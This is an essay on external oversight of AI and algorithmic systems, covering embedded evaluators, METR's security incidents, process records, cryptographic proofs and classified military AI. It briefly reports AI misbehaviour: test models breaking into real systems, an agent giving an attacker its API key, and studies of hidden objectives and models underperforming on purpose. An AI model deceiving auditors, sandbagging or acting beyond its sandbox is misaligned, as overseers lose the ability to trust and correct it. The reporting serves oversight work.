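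The team's six members use Anthropic's laptops, offices and internal tools, with roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the terms of publication. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

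A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding results) run. Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, have other assignments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets common protocols, including a secure on-site environment, a procedure for disputes and delays before publication.

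| Arrangement | Scope | Place and equipment | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic's laptops, offices and internal tools | METR's own assessments, with no veto | Narrow categories fixed beforehand |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own controls; six people for four months | Inside OpenAI, with tools and computing supplied | Two reports | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
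| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of selected alignment tests; six weeks | OpenAI's devices, computing and workspace | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run; a second study, of monitoring, agreed in outline | OpenAI's common protocols | Independent, after a possible delay | Confidential information |
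| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Goodfire's own analysis software | Findings as the work proceeds, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

The biggest difference is in scope, since METR's staff at Anthropic can follow a question from one team to another, whereas OpenAI's assessors each have an agreed subject. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce can ask for more and will report which requests OpenAI refuses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027 but have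 not settled the details.

Having evaluators use company hardware is a sensible precaution, because the material never has to reach their own systems. But whoever administers a laptop can usually see what its user opens, so the company may learn what the evaluators suspect before they have finished looking. OpenAI also approves the individuals Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

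Conversations are harder to confine than files. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark or a misunderstanding, but an employee's warning can go unpublished if OpenAI will not confirm it and Apollo cannot establish it independently. Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot.

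Redaction terms can vary between assessments even when the company and the evaluator are the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after Anthropic described its narrow redaction categories. Yet for that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that this had happened. To know how free an evaluator was, a reader has to check the terms of the particular report, because the general announcement may not describe them.

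In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others asked in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), that evaluators keep full editorial control, publish the terms of their access, and have no other significant business with the company. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and has published its terms, but the ban on results about internal-only models restricts its editorial control. Whether Goodfire meets the conditions is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

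Overseers also need the skill to use their access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

### The overseer as a target

An organisation that holds several companies' secrets is worth attacking even if each company guards its own well. METR was aware of this risk before 2026, and in February METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers testing an unreleased model know about it. They refer to the model by an animal codename, and only they can see its outputs. Most of METR's services accept logins only from approved devices. New staff go through mock questioning, partly because refusing to answer can also reveal information. If someone readily confirms that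 METR does not have access to one model but declines to answer about the next, the listener can infer that METR may have access to the second.

Two incidents followed within three months. METR (2026) published its account of them in August.

In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in its app, which was written largely by AI, silently switched the login off. An attacker found the site and asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that let it use an AI company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so much computing and because the company had donated the credits, so no bill arrived. The key gave access only to public models, and METR found no sign that the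 attacker got any further.

The May incident came closer to the material that companies worry about. Someone warned METR that hackers, apparently after money and perhaps access to frontier models, were targeting it. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was not supposed to contain anything sensitive, but it held some outputs from restricted models. The attackers touched the faulty entry point in passing. METR took it offline, put it back a few days later, and learned of the flaw only after that, when an independent researcher reported it. METR believes nobody took non-public data.

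Restricting access worked in March, when the carelessly secured server held no sensitive credentials because its owner had none. It partly failed in May because someone had put restricted outputs in the wrong place, and access rules for a database offer little protection to data that belongs in a different one. METR has since moved its public applications to separate infrastructure, hired a head of security, introduced security reviews for researchers' online apps, and added spending alerts to its keys where it can. Calif, the security firm that later reported one of the PHP flaws, checked METR's findings on the March theft and ran further test attacks after the second incident. The evidence that nothing sensitive escaped comes from METR and its consultant. METR also showed the post to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes at their request.

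Official overseers have lost more. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, disclosed that intruders had been reading its staff's emails. Bloomberg reported that they had reached about 100 accounts and 150,000 messages since 2023. Some messages described the financial condition of banks under examination. In response, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon shared less with the agency electronically. The episode is directly relevant to the AI companies because Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Hackers also broke into the European Medicines Agency in 2020 and stole documents on Covid-19 vaccines. Some of these later appeared online, altered in ways that the agency warned could undermine trust in the vaccines.

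People authorised to see sensitive material can also leak it. Charles Littlejohn was a contractor at the IRS, whose records Elzayn's team studied. He took the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans and gave them to journalists. To avoid the agency's alarms for large transfers, he uploaded the files to a private website. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison in 2024, but the threat of punishment had not deterred him, and the sentence could not make the records confidential again.

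Giving evaluators an AI model creates another kind of exposure, because the model can take actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards for a test, broke into real computer systems. A mistake in an outside evaluator's setup had connected them to the internet. OpenAI disclosed a similar case, in which a model attacked a real website that happened to share its name with the test's fictional target. No secret leaked in either case, but every additional organisation that runs a model with its safeguards off has to build a sealed environment and may build it badly.

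### How many recipients

Suppose each overseer has a 30% chance of finding a particular fault and a 2% chance each year of leaking the material, and that these chances are independent. With five overseers, the chance that at least one finds the fault is 83%, and the risk of a leak during the year is about 10%. With twenty, detection is almost certain, but the risk of a leak is 33%. The first five overseers add far more to the chance of detection than to the risk of a leak, but the next fifteen raise the chance of detection by only 17 percentage points and the risk of a leak by 24.

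Real overseers are not independent. If they use the same methods, they will miss the same faults, so a fifth evaluator with a new approach may be worth more than five who resemble the first. Leaks can also share a cause, such as a flaw in software that all the overseers use. Finding a fault and leaking the material also rarely matter equally. Twenty readers may be too few for an error table, while even a 2% chance of leaking a frontier model's parameters may be too high, so the number of recipients should fall as the material becomes more dangerous to leak.

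Sensitive material can also leak through a company's own employees. If hundreds of them can already open a set of files, showing those files to six visitors adds little risk. Stix and colleagues would limit each employee's access to powerful internal models according to need and, potentially, security clearance. A company that resists outside inspection on security grounds has a weaker case if it has not first restricted access among its own staff.

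OpenAI gives each assessor a separate subject, which limits the damage any one of them could do. A leak from Transluce would reveal much about the company's alignment tests but little about the training run that METR is studying. However, a fault may be visible only to someone who has information about both, for example if a model learned during training to behave well in exactly those tests. To find it, the assessors would have to share information, and each would then hold some of the other's confidential material.

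## What can a review of process show without the model's parameters?

Transluce's assignment at OpenAI is to judge the quality of selected alignment tests, and much of that work depends more on the plans and results than on a copy of the model. Process-focused review extends this approach to a system's whole life, from design to daily supervision.

### Seven kinds of record

| Record | Question it answers | Fault it can expose |
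|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the system for, and what does it predict? | Staff use the model for a task its developers never intended |
| Data origins | Where did the training data come from, and whom do they cover? | Too few examples of some groups, or past discrimination that the model will copy |
| Test plans and results | What did staff test, on whom, and what counted as a pass? | Untested groups, or a pass mark that staff lowered after seeing the results |
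| Approvals | Who accepted which risks, and on what evidence? | A launch before the tests had finished |
| Change records | Is the system in use the one that staff tested? | An update that nobody retested |
| Incident reports | What has gone wrong, and what did the operator do about it? | A fault that recurs because nobody repaired its cause |
| Human power to overrule | Can staff reject the system's output, and do they? | Officials who approve almost everything it recommends |

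Data records can raise a concern before anyone runs the model. Cofone and Strandburg describe a CV-screening model at Amazon that systematically disadvantaged women, probably because the company had trained it on biased data about past employees. A reviewer who knew where the data came from could have predicted the problem.

Change records can expose faults that close study of a model would miss. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) notes that many American jurisdictions require officials to certify voting software before an election. In many cases, officials then used newer, uncertified versions under pressure to add functions or fix bugs. Even a line-by-line review of the certified program would not have covered the software actually used.

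Reviewers often learn most by comparing records. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical benefits check tested it in March with one cut-off for the age of an account, and a manager approved it in April. The change log shows that an engineer altered the cut-off in June, but the test file contains nothing later than March. The reviewer can tell that nobody has tested the check in its current form, even if the operator has blacked out both cut-offs.

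But the operator writes these records and could falsify them. Kroll and colleagues point out that a log is an ordinary file, which someone can rewrite to describe events that never happened. Falsifying a log is harder if each entry goes to a separate system that the staff who run the model cannot edit. A reviewer can also pick a few real cases and trace each one from the input data to the final decision.

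### What an adversary could take from the records

Most process records help an adversary less than a cut-off or a set of parameters would, because they describe nothing that a fraudster could alter in a claim. The exceptions are records that reveal gaps. If a test plan covers only claims below £1,000, a fraudster may conclude that the system is weaker on larger ones. If a plan tests a chatbot's safeguards only in English, an attacker may try another language. A detailed report of a successful fraud is close to a set of instructions until the operator fixes the weakness. An attacker can use a full list of the websites that supply a model's training data to choose where to plant misleading text. Staffing records can also help an adversary, for example by showing that one official checks 400 cases a day, spending about a minute on each.

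An authorised body needs the full test plan because it is looking for gaps in the testing. The public version can give the results and list the broad areas that remain untested, if the list is vague enough to be safe. Once the operator has closed a gap, it has little reason to keep the old plan secret.

### Error rates as a trigger for disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg would use test results to decide how much else an operator must reveal. The operator would publish an error profile, and the size of the errors, their direction, and their spread across groups would determine whether it must explain itself and disclose more.

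Suppose the benefits check handles 10,000 claims from two groups of people.

| Group | Claims | Honest claims delayed | False claims paid | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,800 | 117 | 117 | 3% |
| B | 2,200 | 700 | 70 | 35% |
| Both | 10,000 | 817 | 187 | 10% |

The error rate in group B is almost twelve times that in group A, but B is small, so the overall rate is a moderate-looking 10%. More than four honest claims were delayed for every false claim paid. A fraudster could not learn from the table what triggers the check or where the cut-off lies.

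These figures do not prove that the operator has done anything wrong. Criminal courts deliberately let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones, so it can be reasonable to make one kind of error more often than the other. Cofone and Strandburg think the same reasoning applies to food aid, where turning away a family in need is almost certainly worse than feeding one that is not. A benefits office whose mistakes mostly hurt honest claimants would therefore need to justify that imbalance. The gap between the groups might reflect a shortage of data about B, which could be expensive to correct, but Cofone and Strandburg argue that the public should decide whether to accept the gap, since the operator has an interest in saving the money.

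If the operator's explanation fails, the operator might next have to disclose the sources and coverage of its training data, then its test methods, and finally the factors and weights. If disclosing the factors and weights would help people game the system, the operator could give them only to an oversight body.

Whether an operator errs mostly by paying false claims or by delaying honest ones also helps test its claim that secrecy prevents gaming. An operator that already pays many false claims does not seem very worried about undeserved payments, so its concern about gaming deserves suspicion. In the table, the operator pays few false claims, which makes the concern more believable. But the 817 delayed claimants were honest, and knowing more about the check might have helped some of them correct the mistake.

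Equal overall error rates can also hide unequal treatment. Cofone and Strandburg cite COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, which was wrong at about the same rate for black and white defendants. But it more often wrongly predicted that black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

The main practical difficulty in filling in the table is that the operator would have to find out which of the paid claims were false, perhaps by thoroughly investigating a random sample. Cofone and Strandburg answer that an operator with no error figures at all has failed a minimum standard, and that policymakers might forbid it to keep using the system. Without these figures, anyone with the case files can still count how often the check delays each group's claims, although a difference between groups could reflect real differences in fraud. Reviewers should also test the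 model with independent data, because a model can pass on data its developer already knew and fail on fresh data, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*.

### Proof that an operator followed a hidden rule

Error rates summarize many decisions, but a claimant may want to know whether the office decided her case by the same rule as everyone else's. Kroll and colleagues show how an operator can prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without revealing what the rule is.

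Their method depends on a cryptographic commitment. The operator calculates a short string, *c* = Commit(*m*, *r*), from the rule *m* and a random key *r*. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the operator cannot later produce a different rule that matches it. Without the random key, a fraudster could guess "less than 30 days", calculate its string, and see whether it matched. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving facts about trained language models, adds random values to its commitments for the same reason.

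The procedure has six steps:

1. The operator writes the rule as software, commits to it, and publishes the commitment with a reliable date, before it knows whose cases it will decide.
2. If the rule involves chance, the operator arranges for a random starting number that it cannot control, for example from a public draw.
3. For each case, it commits to the data that went in and to the decision that came out.
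4. It produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision, but reveals none of the three.
5. Anyone can check the proof and confirm that the operator used the same commitment to the rule in every case.
6. If someone challenges a decision, a court can order the operator to open the envelopes and can compare the contents with the published strings.

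The public then knows that one rule, which the operator chose in advance, produced all the decisions, but not whether the rule is any good. An office could commit to a rule that delays every claim from people over 50, and each proof would still be valid.

Kroll and colleagues' own example, the lottery for American immigration visas, shows the same limit. The results first announced for 2012 were wrong because of programming errors and lax management. If the State Department had committed to that faulty program, the proofs would have confirmed that it ran exactly as written. Kroll and colleagues therefore ask an oversight body to check that the hidden code does what the law requires. The proofs also can't establish that the data are true, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that invented entries in the lottery are harder to rule out.

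The 2025 paper *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* describes an auditor who checks a bank's hidden credit-risk model and reports "compliant" if the declared model produced the score. A model that discriminated consistently would pass this check.

Proofs can establish more if someone can state the desired property exactly. Kroll and colleagues suggest proving that a person's credit score would have been the same if the software had treated them as the opposite sex. *FairZK* (2025) describes a proof that a hidden model satisfies a mathematical definition of fairness, which took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. People still have to agree on the definition, and the proof does not show whether they chose a good one.

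### Proofs for large language models

Customers of a language model face a problem like the one with voting software. A company may test one model and then quietly serve a cheaper one, and the customer sees only the text. A proof could show that the model the company committed to produced the answer.

The person checking such a proof does not have to repeat the model's work. Most of that work is long sums, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a method called sumcheck verifies a sum without adding it up. Take four hidden numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 2, which total 10. The first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 6. An honest prover sends the line 4 + 2*x*, which equals 4 when *x* is 0 and 6 when *x* is 1. The checker confirms that these values add up to 10, picks a random *x*, say 7, and asks the prover to justify the line's value there, 18.

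A prover who falsely claimed a total of 11 would need a different line, such as 5 + *x*, which equals 12 when *x* is 7. Two different lines meet at most once, so when the checker picks *x* at random from an enormous range, the prover is almost always left with another false number to defend. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. Finally, the checker compares a single value with the commitment, and a false claim will almost certainly fail that check.

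Checking a proof therefore takes little computation, but producing one takes much more. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) called such proofs impractical for language models, citing a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. A year later, in *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. That is about 0.02 seconds per token, compared with about 0.39 for the older system, though the newer system also had better hardware. The proof still took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and cost about 6.4 cents.

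Solberg's proofs do not hide the parameters, so they suit models whose parameters are already public. By the paper's estimate, a company that used them with a secret model would leak the model after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the parameters and works on a model with about 400 billion of them. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time at roughly 71 to 93 times what the model needs to process the same input.

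Both systems prove the behaviour of a simplified model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because rounding in ordinary models varies between machines. Solberg's simplified model picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The proof would cover what a company's customers receive only if the company served them the simplified model.

Song proposes leaving the served model unchanged and checking random samples of its calculations. At the default setting, however, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. The check would catch a provider that sent a whole request to a cheaper model, but not one that carefully mixed tokens from both models.

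Proofs about training take longer to produce. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a small part of a model, takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Reviewers can avoid much of this work by asking about the finished model. With *zkLLMPoT*, an auditor chooses some text and learns a single number, the hidden model's score on it. In ZkAudit, described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to its training data and parameters, and auditors can then request calculations on both. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), one such audit cost between $108, for a copyright check, and $8,456.

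These proofs could make the data and change records much harder to falsify. They cannot replace the rest of the review, because no calculation shows whether a manager had good reasons to approve a release.

### The missing answer in Anthropic's survey

A check of ordinary documents found a mistake in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already outgrown most of the company's tests of independent work, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to the report, none of the participants believed it could.

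METR examined that argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), with access to the survey questions and details of how Anthropic had followed up the answers. Five employees had initially given answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as having said no. Anthropic told METR that this employee had clearly been answering a different question. METR expected the company to correct the report, so it published a second version of its review that allowed for the correction.

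The survey's design was a bigger problem than the miscount. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 1%. Staff were also told that the survey would help decide whether the model belonged in a higher risk category, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk, although METR saw no sign that it had pressed anyone to change them.

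METR also found a gap in the reasoning. A model that cannot fully replace researchers might still speed up AI research dangerously by doing all the engineering and experiments while people choose the direction.

METR judged the evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a field of research. The review is good evidence that checking documents is useful, since nobody could have found the missing answer by studying parameters. But the documents could not establish what the model could do, so METR had to turn to the model's behaviour.

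### When a reviewer needs the model itself

According to Kroll and colleagues, testing a system only from the outside is the least powerful of the available methods. A benefits check with 20 yes-or-no inputs has more than a million possible combinations, so a reviewer who submits 10,000 different claims tests less than 1% of them.

Casper and colleagues (2024) develop this argument for AI models in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs might make a model misbehave. With the parameters, the auditor can search for failures much more efficiently by calculating how each small change to an input would affect the output. The auditor can also inspect and retrain the model to look for hidden abilities.

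The paper asks for process records, including documentation, code, data and internal test results, in addition to the parameters. Its criticism still applies to a reviewer who examines only the records, because test results from a query-only audit leave out the problems that audit could not detect.

Later experiments mostly support Casper and colleagues. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the parameters and training data succeeded, and the one that could only query the model failed. Because that team lacked both, the result does not show that access to the parameters was decisive.

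*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a 2025 experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and others, had a less encouraging result. One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another tried to identify them. Queries failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Access to the parameters gave the reviewers better methods, but no reliable test. Retraining the models on a single correct example consistently brought out their full ability, but it also improved some of the honest models, which caused false alarms.

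Outsiders can learn a lot from the file of a much simpler model. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. In 2021 the city's court of audit warned that some inputs could produce biased results, and the city suspended the model. The auditors had identified a danger in how the system worked, but the public still did not know how large the effect was. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the code, model file and training data, and ran the model on different profiles. In 2023 they reported that it gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and those who spoke little Dutch.

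The journalists could have made many of the same measurements if the city had offered a query service with no limit on the number of questions. With the file, they could work without the city's cooperation and without the city seeing what they tried. A higher score does not prove that the model was wrong about a particular person, so they could measure disparities in suspicion scores more easily than mistakes.

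A reviewer should therefore ask for the parameters when an important question depends on them and safer material cannot answer it. Four situations justify the request:

- The records contradict each other or the system's behaviour, and the operator cannot explain why.
- Error rates are high, lopsided or uneven across groups, and neither the data nor the code accounts for them.
- The reviewer suspects that the model has an ability or aim that ordinary tests do not reveal, or that it recognises when someone is testing it.
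- The operator has no usable records, perhaps because it bought the system from a supplier that will not share them.

The EU's rule that officials must exhaust documents and data before seeing source code fits most of these situations, but it would work badly for a suspected hidden ability. A developer can keep thorough, honest records and still omit an ability it has not noticed. A reviewer with good grounds for suspicion should therefore be able to request the parameters without first finding a fault in the records. The reviewer can usually run, retrain and inspect the model on the developer's computers without taking a copy.

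## Can oversight work when the AI system itself is classified?

Outsiders often don't know that a military or intelligence AI system exists, and they usually need a security clearance to learn more about it. By contrast, a reviewer who runs a model on its developer's computers at least knows that the model exists.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has worked as a White House lawyer, calls the use of AI in classified national security decisions a "double black box". In an essay for Just Security, she describes the outer box as national security decision-making, which is secret and which Congress and the courts struggle to check. The inner box is the AI system, because users and even programmers generally cannot tell why it made a particular recommendation. An official with a security clearance may therefore have permission to see everything about a system and still not understand it.

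Deeks develops the argument in a 2025 book, and the Miller Center's *Losing public law values* reprints part of it. Government lawyers are supposed to stop illegal operations, but they may be unable to trace a contractor's training data and so cannot tell whether an agency collected some of it without a required warrant. Engineers gain influence at the lawyers' expense because they decide which outcomes the system should prioritise. Blame also becomes harder to assign. After a drone strike kills civilians, outsiders may not know whether the military or the CIA carried it out. If AI was involved, they also have to ask whether the fault lay with the data, the developer or the operator.

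Deeks recalls that, before AI was involved, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how certain NSA surveillance tools worked and so misdescribed them to the court that supervises such surveillance. She expects mistakes of this kind to become common.

### Surrogates for the public

Because the public cannot examine classified AI systems, Deeks would rely on surrogates who can. The traditional ones are Congress, the courts, executive branch lawyers, inspectors general (internal watchdogs who investigate waste and wrongdoing) and whistleblowers. She adds foreign allies, state and local governments, and technology companies. These newer surrogates can set conditions for providing things the government needs, such as intelligence, infrastructure or software.

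Most of her proposals concern Congress. She wants a law governing high-risk national security AI, modelled on the one for covert action, under which the president must approve each operation and report it to the intelligence committees. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book, lists others, including a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, a joint congressional committee on AI, and an expert board with access to secrets, possibly modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

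Patel, who co-directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, supports much of this but doubts that technology companies will restrain the government. Many want it to buy their AI, and Deeks acknowledges that they may misrepresent how well their systems work. Companies that object take a risk. In 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation, although a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation.

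### Sorting the information about a targeting tool

A surrogate needs different information for different questions. For example, a tool might scan drone footage for vehicles that could be missile launchers and propose them as targets for an officer to approve or reject. Information about this tool falls into three groups, based on how much each item would help an enemy and who could use that item to hold the military to account.

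| Information | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and purpose | The public | An enemy will assume that a modern military has such tools, and cannot hide a launcher by knowing it |
| Legal basis | The public | Citizens can dispute an interpretation of the law, but an enemy cannot exploit it |
| Approval rules | The public | They show who answers for a strike |
| Test results | A cleared committee | They show whether the tool works, but also where it fails |
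| Error rates | A cleared committee | They show the danger to civilians, but a breakdown by weather or terrain would tell an enemy when to move |
| Incidents | A cleared committee | They expose recurring faults, but may identify units, places and methods |
| Overrides | A cleared committee | They show whether officers really exercise judgement, but also how often the tool's proposals lead to strikes |
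| Sensor limits | Operators, engineers and a few technical inspectors | They tell an enemy what height, distance or camouflage defeats the camera |
| Thresholds | The same few | They tell an enemy how much to disguise a launcher |
| Parameters | The same few | They let an enemy test disguises on a private copy |

Some classified performance information could be made public. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in a US Army corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven, the military's AI targeting system, managed about 60%, and less than half that in snow. The overall figure helps citizens judge whether the system is ready and gives an enemy little to act on, but an enemy who knew the snow figure could exploit it by moving tanks in winter. The military could therefore publish a rounded overall error rate and give the committee the breakdown.

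Approval rules can also contain details worth hiding. For example, an enemy that knows how long an officer has to decide might exploit that limit by sending many decoys at once. The public version of the rules could still state who decides and what they must check.

Deeks wants the executive to practise "radical transparency" about its intended uses of AI, and points to the Defense Department's published directive on autonomous weapons. Patel notes that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate" or specifying who should define it. Publication alone would not make such a rule useful. Patel offers a better precedent in the surveillance court's opinions, which Congress required the government to review for declassification. Even redacted, the opinions showed the public how some programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the rules.

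Agencies sometimes refuse to disclose information much less sensitive than the details of a classified AI system. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) describes a suit on behalf of The War Horse, a news organisation that wants to know how senior military officials use generative AI tools.

### What a committee could do with the figures

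Patel asks whether members of Congress and their staff have the expertise to evaluate such information even if they get it. Deeks concedes that Congress knew far too little about AI, at least until mid-2023, and has long had trouble understanding complicated secret programmes.

A single figure can mislead a committee that lacks this expertise. Suppose the targeting tool examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It flags 90 of the launchers and 198 (2%) of the other vehicles. The military could truthfully report that the tool classified 98% of vehicles correctly. But 69% of the 288 vehicles it proposed as targets were not launchers.

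The override figures would then show whether officers catch these mistakes. If officers approve 95% of the proposals, they approve about 274 vehicles, and at least 184 of those are not launchers. A committee could work this out without knowing the tool's thresholds or parameters, but someone on its staff would need to know to ask for the share of proposals that were wrong. The permanent staff that Deeks wants for her joint committee would help.

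In December 2023, after taking evidence for most of a year, a UK House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. The committee told the government that Parliament has established ways of handling sensitive information, and that ministers must not use secrecy to avoid accountability. The committee learned a good deal, but because it worked mainly from public evidence, it could examine policy much more closely than the performance of any particular weapon.

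Deeks's models for notifying Congress pose another problem because they cover separate events, such as covert operations and troop deployments. The War Powers Resolution, for example, gives the president 48 hours to report a deployment. Patel points out that an AI system supporting commanders may run continuously in the background. If the targeting tool proposes 200 vehicles a day, it makes 73,000 proposals a year, and a notice for each would be useless. Congress would have to choose which events require notice. It could require regular totals, plus a prompt notice when the military first uses a tool in combat, substantially changes it, finds that its error rate exceeds the rate in testing, or kills civilians in a strike that the tool proposed. The military can reliably report the last two only if it investigates its own strikes.

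### Secrecy that protects the agency

Classification can also hide failure. Deeks argues that secrecy reduces the number of people who might improve a policy beforehand and helps officials conceal mistakes afterwards. Her example is the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. She thinks Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such broad authority to fight if more members had known the truth. American rules forbid officials to classify information to conceal errors or avoid embarrassment, but the agency that made the error is normally the one that applies the rule.

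Journalists and campaigners may then have to work from leaks. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said it was wrong in about 10% of cases and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking a target. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, concluded later that year that Israel's digital targeting tools appeared to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Outsiders still cannot settle the dispute, because only a cleared overseer could obtain Lavender's error rate and the record of human checks.

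Defence writers have a serious counterargument. An enemy that understands a targeting tool can hide from it, and might also make a bus resemble a launcher, so disclosure meant to protect civilians could endanger them. Secret capabilities can also lose their value quickly once rivals know how to counter them. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Brendan Green and Austin Long, 2020), a study of secret military capabilities during the Cold War, argues for selective disclosure. Revealing a capability can deter a rival, but is worthwhile only if the rival cannot easily counter it or the state has other capabilities to fall back on.

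This argument supports hiding sensor limits and thresholds much better than hiding a legal opinion. It also leaves out accountability. A government that discloses only what deters its rivals will tend to publicise successes, but the committee also needs to know about failures, such as a tool that doesn't work in snow.

### The US framework for testing frontier models

The government can also classify its own tests of commercial models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed officials to develop a classified way of measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models for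 up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government and developers would choose together.

The order classifies the benchmarks. It also classifies the threshold, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order does not classify the framework, and observers expected to read it. A White House official told Axios that such documents being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

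OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the White House's AI framework, Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) adds that officials presented the final text at a meeting in early August but did not let attendees scan or photograph it, so the companies are now essentially relying on memory. Such strict access control is odd for rules that companies are supposed to follow.

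Some of the contents leaked anyway. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) says that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks and excludes open models, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

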